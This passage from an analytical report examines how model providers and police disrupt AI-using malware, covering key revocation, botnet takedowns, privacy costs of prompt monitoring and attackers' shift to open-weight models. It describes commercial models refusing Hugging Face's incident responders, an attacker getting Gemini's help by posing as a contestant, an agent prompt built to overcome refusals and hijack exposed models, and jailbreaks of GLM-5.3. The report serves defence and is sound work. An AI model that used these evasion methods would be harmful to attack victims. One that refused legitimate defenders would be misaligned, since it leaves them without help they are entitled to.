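The study tested models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and counted vague answers as refusals, so its percentages may not apply to current models. But the problem has continued. In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a security test, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified the models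 as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. Cisco Talos says this delayed the response, although Hugging Face says its staff still did in hours what would usually take days.

Bianco (2026) concludes in *Sorry, I can't help with that* that security teams should set their own limits on the models they use. Luta Security, a consultancy, wants providers to give defenders broad access as fast as possible. Both are right that refusals can slow defenders down during an attack. But providers can't believe everyone who claims to be a defender, since an attacker got help from Gemini by saying they were in a hacking competition.

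Refusing whole classes of requests is also a poor way to stop PROMPTSTEAL and HONESTCUE, because their requests look harmless. An analyst studying them may paste in text full of alarming terms, so a strict model could easily refuse the analyst while answering the malware. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing how much an answer would contribute to an attack with how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users need it. That could reduce needless refusals, but it would probably still let PROMPTSTEAL's requests through, so the provider would have to stop them by disabling the API key they use.

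Providers can verify a researcher's identity outside the conversation, so they don't have to rely on a model to judge whether the researcher is telling the truth. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, gives people who verify their identity more freedom to do security work. Anthropic limits its Mythos 5.1 model to vetted organisations, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. But these schemes make an approved researcher's key more valuable to a thief, and research organisations lose keys too, as METR's experience shows. Approved keys should therefore have spending limits and, where possible, work only from the researcher's own network.

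### The privacy cost of monitoring

A provider that searches its customers' prompts for signs of malware handles a lot of innocent people's information. A hospital's prompts may contain patients' records, and the patients have no say in how long the provider keeps them. A provider that keeps prompts to look for abuse stores far more information than the judge let the US government keep in the Coreflood case.

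Anthropic made this trade-off explicit in June 2026, when it required customers of Claude Fable 5 and its other most capable models to let it keep prompts and responses for at least 30 days, with no option for zero data retention. According to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, Anthropic reasoned that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. That is a fair argument in the case of malware like PROMPTSTEAL.

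The rule also applied to customers who had chosen a middleman for privacy. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, required them to agree that it could store their data and share it with the model's developer. InfoQ (2026) reported that some had chosen the service specifically to avoid this. According to a reply in *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models*, on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, neither Cursor's privacy setting nor a customer's own API key exempted them from the rule.

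After businesses objected, Anthropic began offering some customers zero data retention for a limited time while it introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under this system, automated monitoring will continue, but customers will be able to keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure they control. CX Today advises customers to ask whether a provider's staff can read any data that remains, and what "zero retention" covers, because a provider might delete prompts but keep logs or safety alerts.

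If customers hold their own records, fewer outsiders have copies of patients' data, but Anthropic may then need a customer's help to investigate past requests. The owner of a stolen key has good reason to help, but may not be reachable while the malware is still running. Anthropic will also have to be careful about which customers qualify, because an attacker who controlled the account would want to delete the records.

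## How long takedowns have held

On 11 November 2008, two network companies stopped carrying traffic for McColo, the hosting firm behind much of the world's spam. They stopped serving a customer, as a model provider does when it closes an account. The journalist Brian Krebs had spent months collecting evidence about McColo and contacted the two companies that week, according to Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008).

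Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. Other reported falls ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the lowest figures probably came from organisations that counted spam only after its lists had blocked most of it. If so, people with good filters may have noticed little change.

A few days later, McColo got back online for a few hours through another network company, Telia. Spamhaus saw the infected computers send spam again until Telia cut the connection.

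Two weeks after the McColo shutdown, the security company MessageLabs found that spam had doubled in a week (Prince, 2008, *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown*). Spam took much longer to return to its old level. Google dated the full recovery to the second half of March 2009, about four months after the shutdown, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). MessageLabs dated it to February, eWeek reported. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that 87% of the regions that sent spam had seen some reduction, but that the number of known sources was still growing.

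Nadji and colleagues note that if a botnet found its controllers by domain name, its operators only had to rent a server elsewhere and point the name at it.

### TrickBot, Emotet, Qakbot and Lumma

TrickBot, Emotet and Qakbot began as banking malware and later gave ransomware gangs a way into company networks. Lumma is an infostealer that its developer rents to other criminals. In the table, the figures for each takedown come from the police forces and companies that carried it out. The figures for the malware's return come mainly from companies that track malware: Check Point for TrickBot, Lumen for Emotet, Microsoft for Qakbot and Trend Micro for Lumma.

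| | TrickBot | Emotet | Qakbot | Lumma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of action | October 2020 | January 2021 | August 2023 | May 2025 |
| Seized or disabled | 120 of 128 known servers | Hundreds of servers | 52 servers | About 2,300 domains |
| Machines affected | Over 1 million since 2016 | 1.6 million in under ten months | Over 700,000 | 394,000 in two months |
| Arrests | None at the time; two alleged developers in 2021 | Two reported in Ukraine | None | None |
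| Clean-up of infected machines | Warnings through internet providers | Police sent out a file that removed Emotet in April 2021 | The FBI sent out a program that removed Qakbot | Warnings based on sinkhole data |
| First return | Within days | November 2021, after nearly ten months | December 2023, after less than four months | Within weeks |
| Scale after return | Top of Check Point's monthly malware ranking by May 2021 | About 130,000 machines by March 2022 | Small phishing campaigns | Close to its usual level by July 2025 |

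The machine counts cover different periods, so they don't reliably show which operation was the largest. The dates of return are more informative. Emotet and Qakbot were inactive for months and were much smaller when they returned. In both cases, the police had taken over the control channel and used it to remove the malware.

Microsoft had no such control over TrickBot. While it was disabling the servers it had identified, the operators tried to add 59 more. Microsoft disabled 58 of those too, but the operators could keep renting servers.

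TrickBot's survival also undid some of the work against Emotet. Emotet returned partly through machines already infected with TrickBot, which downloaded a new copy of Emotet. The same could happen to a model provider that cut off one program while an accomplice's malware remained on the victims' computers.

Qakbot's low numbers make the takedown look somewhat more successful than it was, because they cover only the malware and not the people behind it. In October 2023, Cisco Talos reported that criminals linked to Qakbot had continued to distribute other malware after the takedown. US prosecutors alleged in 2025 that Qakbot's leader had kept attacking companies by other means. Similarly, a provider can't conclude that an attacker has given up just because a particular prompt never reappears.

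### Operation Endgame and Sality

Since May 2024, police in Europe and North America have repeatedly targeted this kind of malware in Operation Endgame. In May 2025 they took down more than 300 servers and obtained arrest warrants for 20 people, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). That November they took down or disrupted over 1,025 servers and arrested the suspected main operator of VenomRAT, a program for controlling computers remotely, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks* reported. DanaBot, one of the earlier targets, had resurfaced by then, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

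In June 2026 the police and their partners acted against 326 servers and 142 domains, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*. Operation Endgame's website describes this phase as a change of strategy, aimed at the whole "assembly line" of cybercrime. Two of the targets, Amadey and StealC, worked together. Amadey gets into a computer, and StealC then steals the passwords.

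The latest phase, announced on 12 November 2026, tests that strategy. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains belonging to three malware operations. Of the servers, 102 belonged to StealC. The June action didn't finish StealC, though it isn't clear whether its operators had set up these servers since then or the police had missed them in June.

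Gootloader, another of the three, spreads through fake legal documents on hacked websites. The police and their partners seized servers and also cleaned 681 of those sites, removing places where new victims would have picked up the malware. The US Justice Department links Gootloader to at least 25,000 infections and about $28.8 million in losses since 2018.

Server counts measure how much work the police did. The police hit over four times as many servers in November 2025 as in November 2026, but they didn't necessarily prevent four times as much crime. The number of victims warned comes closer to measuring the benefit. Zorz (2026), in *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*, reports that victim data will go to services such as Have I Been Pwned, which tells people when their passwords have leaked.

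The other large botnet action of 2026 was against Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet active since at least 2003. On 31 August, US and European authorities, the security company CrowdStrike and the non-profit Shadowserver used the botnet's peer-to-peer design to cut off more than 15,000 machines, according to Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. Sality had up to a million machines at its peak (The Brussels Times, *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*, 2026), so most of its decline came before the takedown. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* noted that the longer job of finding and cleaning the remaining machines had only begun.

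### Domains that takedowns missed

Nadji and colleagues built a system to check whether past takedowns had covered all of a botnet's domains. They started with the domains named in the court papers and used records from a large North American internet provider to look for other domains that had pointed to the same servers in the week before the takedown. From these, they identified the domains that known malware had contacted and, separately, those with a bad reputation score. They also ran malware samples while blocking their connections to see whether the malware had a backup channel.

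To measure coverage, they compared how often computers looked up each set of domains on a typical day in the two weeks around the takedown:

takedown improvement ratio = median daily lookups of the domains they found ÷ median daily lookups of the domains in the takedown

A ratio of 1 or less suggests that the takedown covered the domains that mattered. A higher one suggests that it missed some.

For domains linked to known malware, the ratio was 0.91 for the Kelihos spam botnet and 0.98 for a botnet that used Zeus, so both takedowns did well. The ratio was 13.8 for Microsoft's 2012 action against Nitol, malware that used addresses under the domain 3322.org. Microsoft took control of the whole domain but redirected only the addresses it had identified as malicious, and the malware also used domains outside 3322.org.

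These ratios depend heavily on which domains count as malicious. When reputation scores are used to identify them instead of known malware, the ratio rises to 5.7 for Kelihos and 3.9 for Zeus. Nadji and colleagues had no definitive list of malicious domains, so some of the extra domains may not have been malicious.

Kelihos returned even though the takedown covered its domains well. Its malware had a peer-to-peer backup channel, and new variants soon appeared. When security companies later took down a second version, a very similar network replaced it in less than a day, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013).

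Nadji and colleagues nevertheless judged that defenders could probably disable 42 of 45 botnets active in April 2013 by seizing only their domains. Of those 42, 25 had no backup and 17 had a fixed list of extra domains, which defenders could also seize. This is a forecast, since nobody carried out the 42 takedowns. It also covers only existing infections, and the operators could still have infected new machines with a better program.

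A model provider could calculate a similar ratio. Suppose it revokes a key that malware was using for 400 requests a day, then searches for the malware's prompt and finds 1,000 requests a day across all its customers, including those 400. The ratio is 1,000 ÷ 400 = 2.5, and 60% of the malware's requests came through keys that the provider had missed. The provider can count requests in its own records, whereas Nadji and colleagues had to estimate from another company's, but it needs the text of the requests and a prompt that stays the same.

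### DDoS-for-hire services

The best long-term measurements concern a different crime, the sale of DDoS attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. A booter that loses its web address can register another, much as an attacker who loses an API key can get a new one.

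In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted weekly attacks using decoy servers that attackers tried to exploit to amplify their traffic. They used the trend and the time of year to estimate how many attacks to expect, then looked for periods well below that level. They found five between June 2016 and April 2019, each after a police action, a court case or the closure of a marketplace.

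| Event | Estimated fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a person connected to the vDOS booter (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, and other actions (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
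| The FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers found the drops in attacks first and matched them to events afterwards, so some of the matches could be coincidences. The differences between countries make that less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, for example, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but more than doubled in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. The researchers think the Dutch increase was revenge.

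Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a larger campaign in *Assessing the Aftermath*. The FBI seized the domains of 48 booters in December 2022, and 11 booters lost theirs in May 2023, nine of them for the second time. The researchers ran the page that visitors to the seized domains saw, so they could count the visits directly. They also used discussions among the booters' customers and four separate sets of attack records.

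Of the 48 booters, 25 returned, half of those 25 within 19 hours. All 11 from the second round of takedowns returned, typically within two days. Some operators had bought spare domains in advance.

The booters that returned received 80–90% less traffic on their new domains than on their old ones. The total number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% after the first round of takedowns but recovered in about six weeks, and the second round had no clear effect on it. The two largest booters, which carried out more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds, and new booters apparently replaced those that had closed.

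Even the six-week fall may be partly seasonal, since attacks often drop around Christmas. But in 2022 they dropped in all four sets of records, which hadn't happened the year before.

These results matter to model providers because the same campaign can look like a success or a failure depending on how it is measured. It was a failure if judged by how long booters took to return, but a great success if judged by their traffic afterwards. Judged by the number of attacks, which is what matters to victims, it was a modest success that lasted six weeks. A provider can normally use only the first two measures, because it sees what happens on its own service but not how many people the attacker goes on to harm.

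### Why some effects last longer

The evidence that arrests make a takedown's effects last is weak. Collier and colleagues found that two sentencings preceded falls in attacks, but other well-publicised court cases had no measurable effect. TrickBot continued after the arrests of two alleged developers. GameOver Zeus never regained its former size, even though nobody arrested its alleged administrator.

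Complete coverage matters more, because a botnet that keeps one working channel can rebuild through it. Microsoft disabled 94% of TrickBot's known servers, and TrickBot was back within days. As Kelihos showed, a takedown also has to cover channels that defenders haven't yet seen in use. For malware that calls a model, those could include a key for a second provider or an ordinary command-and-control (C2) server.

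Removing the malware has the best record among the four large operations. An operator who gets a new server after a clean-up has no machines to reconnect to it and must infect new ones, which would explain why Emotet and Qakbot came back so small. The effect of removal is hard to separate from that of complete coverage, however, because the police could remove the malware only after taking over the channel that controlled it. Clean-up is much slower when it relies on the machines' owners, as the long survival of Conficker showed.

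Loss of trust can also drive away a criminal's customers. Before the first round of booter seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booter websites that recorded people who registered and then warned them that DDoS attacks are illegal. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary of the research, argues that customers may not sign up for another service if they fear the police run it. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on HackForums than researchers had found five years earlier. But attacks recovered quickly, which suggests that enough customers remained or that new ones arrived.

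Lumma lost 2,300 domains in the May 2025 takedown but recovered within about two months. That autumn, unknown people published personal details of its alleged developers, and Trend Micro saw Lumma's activity fall as customers moved to rivals, including StealC. The damage to its reputation among criminals may have hurt Lumma more than the takedown did, but its activity was rising again by late October.

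A model provider could use this against a reseller like Jet Night. If the keys behind the service kept failing within hours, some subscribers would presumably stop paying. The same approach would not help against APT28, the group behind PROMPTSTEAL, because it has no customers.

### The value of a temporary effect

A takedown prevents crime while the botnet is down, even if the botnet later returns, though critics often treat its return as proof that the operation failed. If spam fell by 60% after McColo closed and then climbed steadily back over four months, the average reduction was 30%, which is equivalent to about five weeks with no spam. This figure is rough because spam did not recover quite so evenly, but it is a large effect for two companies disconnecting one customer.

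Vu and colleagues accept that repeated seizures won't stop committed booter operators, but think the seizures can make the business hard to run at scale, especially in school holidays, when attacks normally rise. They would consider it a significant success if only skilled people could still carry out attacks. According to Dark Reading, even takedowns that failed to cripple a botnet have improved legal strategies and brought researchers and the police closer together.

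The case against a takedown is strongest when the operation takes months and the effect lasts days, as with Kelihos.B. A takedown can also use up effort that would have done more good if defenders had spent it warning victims, and a short interruption may teach the operators to build a more resilient botnet. Google thought that spammers had adopted new strategies to avoid another shutdown like McColo's.

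For a model provider, the effort required is a weaker objection, because revoking a key takes minutes. If malware steals documents from five new victims a day and its author needs three days to release a version with a new key, one revocation spares about 15 people. Revoking the key is worthwhile even if the author always comes back, as long as it doesn't harm the key's rightful owner.

How much good repeated revocations do depends on the provider's speed. Suppose an attacker always needs three days to replace a lost key. If the provider takes 21 days to find and revoke each one, as long as the stolen keys in the METR and ShinyHunters cases kept working, the malware has access for 21 days out of every 24, or about 88% of the time. If the provider takes one day, the malware has access for one day in four, or 25%. In general:

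share of time with access = days to cut-off ÷ (days to cut-off + days to return)

The attacker's recovery time is the same in both cases. The formula is pessimistic about malware with a built-in key, because copies already on victims' machines may never get a replacement. It is too optimistic if the attacker keeps several keys ready.

### What a provider could publish

A provider should count its response as a success if the malware loses access quickly, doesn't regain it, and harms fewer people as a result. Outsiders could judge most of this using four measures.

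The provider should report the median and slowest times from the first malicious request to cut-off. It should separate the time it took to notice the malware from the time it took to act, because a provider that is slow to notice needs better detection, whereas one that is slow to act probably has a problem with staffing or procedure.

**Time to return** is the time until the same malware, or a recognisable successor, gets a working key from the same provider. The provider should choose a fixed period in advance, perhaps 90 days, and report how many of the programs it cut off came back in that time. An attacker who has moved to another company's model will look to the provider like one who has stopped, so a low rate of return isn't enough to show that anyone is safer.

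The useful figure for victims warned is the number of people or organisations a warning reached, alongside the number the provider believes the malware affected. Emails that nobody opened shouldn't count. Victims should be easier to reach with VOLTA, whose requests describe them, than with PROMPTSTEAL, which may leave only a network address.

After a provider revokes a key, the most useful count is the number of different addresses that still send it in an hour, which gives a rough idea of how many machines are still infected. The total number of refused requests is much less useful, because one machine that retries every second can produce 86,400 a day. A fall in the number of addresses could mean that owners have cleaned their computers or that the attacker has sent out a new key.

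No model provider appears to publish any of these four measures regularly for malware that calls its models. The announcements about PROMPTFLUX and SesameOp included neither the date access was cut off nor any later check for whether the malware had returned. Anthropic has reported how long a stolen key worked in one case. The figure it publishes regularly is the total number of accounts it bans, which is comparable to a police count of seized servers.

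## Where attackers go when access is cut

An attacker whose account is closed may just move to another service instead of stopping, which is called displacement. The table lists the five main places an attacker can get a model, from the one where other people keep the most control to the one where they keep the least.

| Destination | Cost to the attacker | Quality and speed | What others can see | Who could still act |
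|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another hosted provider | A new account and the usual fees | Little or no loss | The new provider receives every request | The new provider, and any aggregator in between |
| Stolen access | Nothing, or a reseller's discounted price | No loss until the key stops working | The provider receives the requests under a victim's name | The provider, the account's owner and the reseller's suppliers |
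| Other people's exposed servers | Nothing, because the owner pays | Mostly small models on unreliable machines | The owner could look but rarely does; some servers are decoys | The owner, and the company that hosts or connects the server |
| An open-weight model on rented machines | Rent for every hour the machines run | Depends on how large a model the attacker can afford | The hosting company sees a customer and traffic, but not normally prompts | The hosting company, domain registrars and the police |
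| A small model on the victim's machine | No fees, but a very large file to deliver | The weakest answers, and slow on an ordinary computer | Nothing outside the victim's network | Defenders on that network and antivirus companies |

Only the last of these makes the malware itself much bigger. With the other four, the model stays on someone else's machine.

### Another hosted provider

The easiest move for an attacker who loses access is to open an account with a different company. Many AI services accept requests in the format that OpenAI uses, so a program written for one often works with another after small changes. VOLTA and CLOSEDQUORUM don't need those changes, because they are already set up to try several models.

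If the model has open weights, an attacker can switch hosts without losing any quality, because several companies can host the same model. PROMPTSTEAL used Alibaba's model through Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had blocked it, APT28 could have gone to another host and received much the same commands. The maker of a closed model has more control. For example, an attacker can reach Claude only through Anthropic or a company that Anthropic supplies.

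Some hosted models also refuse much less than others. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test models, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack networks or develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). They published this four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so they presumably tested the hosted version's safeguards.

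An attacker whom Claude refuses might therefore get help from another provider's hosted model. But that provider still receives the prompts and can close the account. Whether it does may depend on whether the first provider warns it.

### Stolen access

A banned attacker can also return to the same provider through LLMjacking. HackingPassion describes a marketplace that sells access to more than 30 AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at 40% to 60% below normal prices. HackingPassion reports that the computing power comes from hijacked servers, but Claude runs only on machines that belong to Anthropic or its partners, so at least the access to Claude must come from somebody's account.

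The discount would hardly matter to the operators of PROMPTSTEAL, which makes only a couple of short requests for each victim. Stolen access is more useful to them because the provider would ban the account's owner instead of them.

Thieves can get several providers' keys at once by breaking into an AI gateway, software that passes an organisation's requests to different model providers and usually stores a key for each. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) examined such attacks for Microsoft, including some on the gateway LiteLLM. The intruders stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Mining needs computing power but no AI model, so these attacks are poor evidence that anyone was trying to replace a closed account.

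The gateway's owner is well placed to notice misuse because every request to every provider passes through the gateway. The owner loses this advantage if the thief copies the keys and uses them elsewhere. Each provider then has to find and revoke the stolen keys it issued.

### Other people's model servers

Many people run open-weight models on their own computers with a free program called Ollama. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 survey by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

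An attacker couldn't rely on most of these servers. The scans found 36% of them only once, while about 23,000, or 13%, accounted for three quarters of all sightings. SentinelLABS identified 5,000 that were both capable and usually available, but even these were online only 87% of the time on average, equivalent to about three hours offline each day.

The models on these servers also tend to be small. The most common size was between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and most owners had compressed their models to save memory, which usually makes them somewhat less accurate. A model like this could probably write PROMPTSTEAL's commands, but would help much less with planning a complicated break-in.

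SentinelLABS worries most about tool calling, which lets a model operate other software and which nearly half of the servers advertised. A stranger who reaches such a server may be able to use the model to operate that software as well as to write text.

#### The agent that Symantec caught

The security company Symantec captured the entire working prompt of an agent designed to take over exposed models. The agent's operators sent it in the summer of 2026 to Symantec's honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Markovic reports that they wanted the model to run the attack itself by scanning for new targets, breaking into websites, stealing databases and passwords, and installing programs that mine cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

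The prompt also contained text meant to overcome refusals, so the operators evidently expected to reach some commercial models. Their targets included gateways to companies' paid accounts as well as people's own servers.

The decoy carried out none of this, so Symantec's report is good evidence of what the operators wanted, but it doesn't show that a hijacked model could do it. The small models in the SentinelLABS survey would probably go off task long before 100,000 steps.

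Many people are looking for exposed models. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, though most were reconnaissance or attempts to use stolen keys. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that decoys run by the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Researchers presumably sent some of this traffic, since SentinelLABS and Censys also had to scan the internet to find the servers they studied.

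According to Symantec, operators who use a stranger's model avoid the cost, stay anonymous and escape provider bans. Bans therefore give attackers a reason to switch to such models, but Symantec doesn't report that any provider had banned these particular operators.

#### Who can close an exposed server

Cloud companies can switch off a customer's server, but the SentinelLABS survey found 56% of the exposed servers on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. For those servers, warning the owner is often the most practical step. The survey couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers. Closing all the exposed servers would depend on thousands of separate owners, much as the Conficker cleanup did.

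Attackers can't easily tell a stranger's server from a decoy, which gives defenders one advantage. Symantec used a decoy to obtain a complete prompt, and a provider could search its own traffic for the same text. For malware that uses hijacked models, a decoy is the closest equivalent to a sinkhole, although it receives only the requests that the malware happens to send to it.

### Rented machines

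An attacker who runs an open-weight model on rented machines doesn't have to send prompts to an AI company, but does have to pay for the machines even when they're idle. Companies that host models normally charge per request.

The cost depends mainly on the model's size:

file size in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters takes up about 10 gigabytes. Kimi K3, with nearly 3 trillion parameters, takes up about 1,500 gigabytes. If a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory rents for $2 an hour, running the smaller model on one chip would cost $1,440 for a 30-day month. Kimi K3 would need at least 19 chips, which would cost about $27,000 a month.

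Anyone can download the best open-weight models, but few attackers could afford to run one continuously for a piece of malware. They would probably use a smaller model, steal the computing power or pay a company that already hosts the large one. If they pay a host, that company can see their requests, as the original provider could.

#### PromptLock

PromptLock, the best-known malware built around an open-weight model, came from a university. ESET (2025) found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal and announced in August 2025 that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program contained plain-language instructions, which it sent through Ollama to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model returned scripts that searched the victim's files, copied some of them and encrypted them.

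ESET had seen no attacks using PromptLock and thought it might be a proof of concept or unfinished work. The Bitcoin address in its ransom instructions was another clue. Notebookcheck noted that it was a well-known address tied to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, so a ransom payment would not have reached the extortionist.

Researchers at New York University then told ESET that the program closely resembled their own prototype. They had written it to study whether a language model could run a ransomware attack from beginning to end, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, this upload caused the confusion.

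Md Raz, the study's lead author, said the team used open-source software, rented hardware and "a couple of GPUs", the chips that run most AI models. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'* also reports that no major antivirus product had detected the file, and that the team withheld much of its material in case attackers used it.

On 3 September, ESET added a note that the study supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. ESET still called the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. Later that month, SentinelLABS presented MalTerminal, which can also produce ransomware and is probably almost two years older than PromptLock.

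*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) concludes that ransomware attacks using AI models are possible even with modest open-weight models. But its prototype lacked features that real ransomware often needs, including ways to survive a restart, spread to other computers and evade detection. The study is good evidence that ransomware can use a model without a commercial provider, but much weaker evidence that such ransomware would succeed against a well-defended company.

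#### What the attacker gives up by self-hosting

PromptLock leaves no external API traffic to track only if its model runs inside the victim's network. Notebookcheck noted that there is no such traffic because PromptLock uses a local model. ESET did see it send requests to an address on the local network, but SecurityWeek reports that this could have been either an Ollama server or a proxy that forwarded the requests to a server outside.

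Malware that calls OpenAI or Hugging Face can hide among legitimate requests to the same company. If the attacker moves to another model outside the victim's network, the requests still have to leave that network, but they go to an unfamiliar server, so the attacker loses some cover.

A rented server is also a single point of failure, as in the simplest botnets. The hosting company can switch it off, and investigators can get a warrant for its contents, which may include prompts and victims' addresses. Botnet takedowns are therefore a better guide to malware with a self-hosted model than to malware that calls a commercial one. After a shutdown, the attacker may soon rent another server, as McColo's customers did.

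Websites that distribute open-weight models could remove versions that someone has adapted for crime, but they can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

### A small model on the victim's machine

Malware could avoid outside servers by carrying its own model. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested seven small models, with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on two narrow tasks that an intruder might want done after a break-in. Some configurations did the tasks reliably, but performance varied a lot with the test conditions, and larger models were not always better. The researchers conclude that these models still need too much computing power for widespread use in malware, though future ones may not.

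Size is a problem. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up about 750 megabytes, while many malware files are no larger than a few megabytes. A file that large takes time to deliver, and the victim's computer may slow down noticeably while the model runs. Antivirus companies could also learn to recognise the model file, even if the model produces different scripts each time.

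Hortea and colleagues write that PromptLock's models need server-class hardware. That is fair for the larger of the two models in the New York University study, but OpenAI designed the smaller one to run in 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. The download, at 10 gigabytes or more, may be a bigger obstacle. If the victim already uses Ollama, an attacker could avoid the download by using that installation, much as QUIETVAULT uses AI tools it finds on the machine.

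Once the model is on the victim's machine, no AI provider or hosting company can interrupt it, so the victim's own defenders have to. *Ransomware 3.0* advises defenders to monitor access to sensitive files and control outgoing requests to language models. Monitoring files should help wherever the model runs, but controlling outgoing requests does nothing to stop a model already on the machine.

For tasks as simple as PROMPTSTEAL's, a few kilobytes of ordinary code would be smaller and faster than any model.

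### How far behind open-weight models are

Closed models held the top eight places in a general ranking of AI models in October 2026, but open-weight models were only a few months behind, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The gap can be wider for cyberattacks than for other work. The Decoder (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks in July 2026, but lagged far behind them in cyber tests.

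The first three rows of the table come from the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI. The last row comes from *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), which reports Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Z.ai's open-weight model of the same name.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Kimi K3: 17 | Leading US models: 28.5 |
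| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | Kimi K3: 1 | The two best: 6 and 7 |
| Flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, out of 41, that the model used to run any code it liked | Kimi K3: 0 | Leading US models: 20 on average |
| Working exploits | GLM-5.3: 50 in 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 |

If each attempt on the simulated network has the same chance of success, the average number needed is one divided by that chance. Kimi K3 would need about ten attempts, and a model that succeeds 65% of the time would need between one and two. Each failure costs the attacker money and gives defenders another opportunity to notice the attack. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The simulated network also had no defenders, so both models would probably need more attempts in a real attack.

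GLM-5.3 came much closer to the closed models a few weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and whose chief executive favours caution about open models. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security research firm, also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models.

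These comparisons may overstate what an attacker loses by moving to an open model. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but an attacker normally has to get past them. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and none of those techniques worked against Claude with its safeguards on. People can also retrain an open model to comply with harmful requests, which Newsroom America describes as surprisingly easy.

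An attacker might get more from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses. Losing access to a closed model probably hurts attackers most when the work is difficult but looks innocent, such as writing a large program in harmless-looking pieces, because the model may help with that until its provider closes the account. PROMPTSTEAL's requests also look innocent, but they are so simple that a much weaker model could handle them.

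#### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can't control an open-weight model after releasing it, but can decide what to train it on. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 23 October 2026. It then tested how well the model could exploit real software flaws. A version trained with that material succeeded at 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

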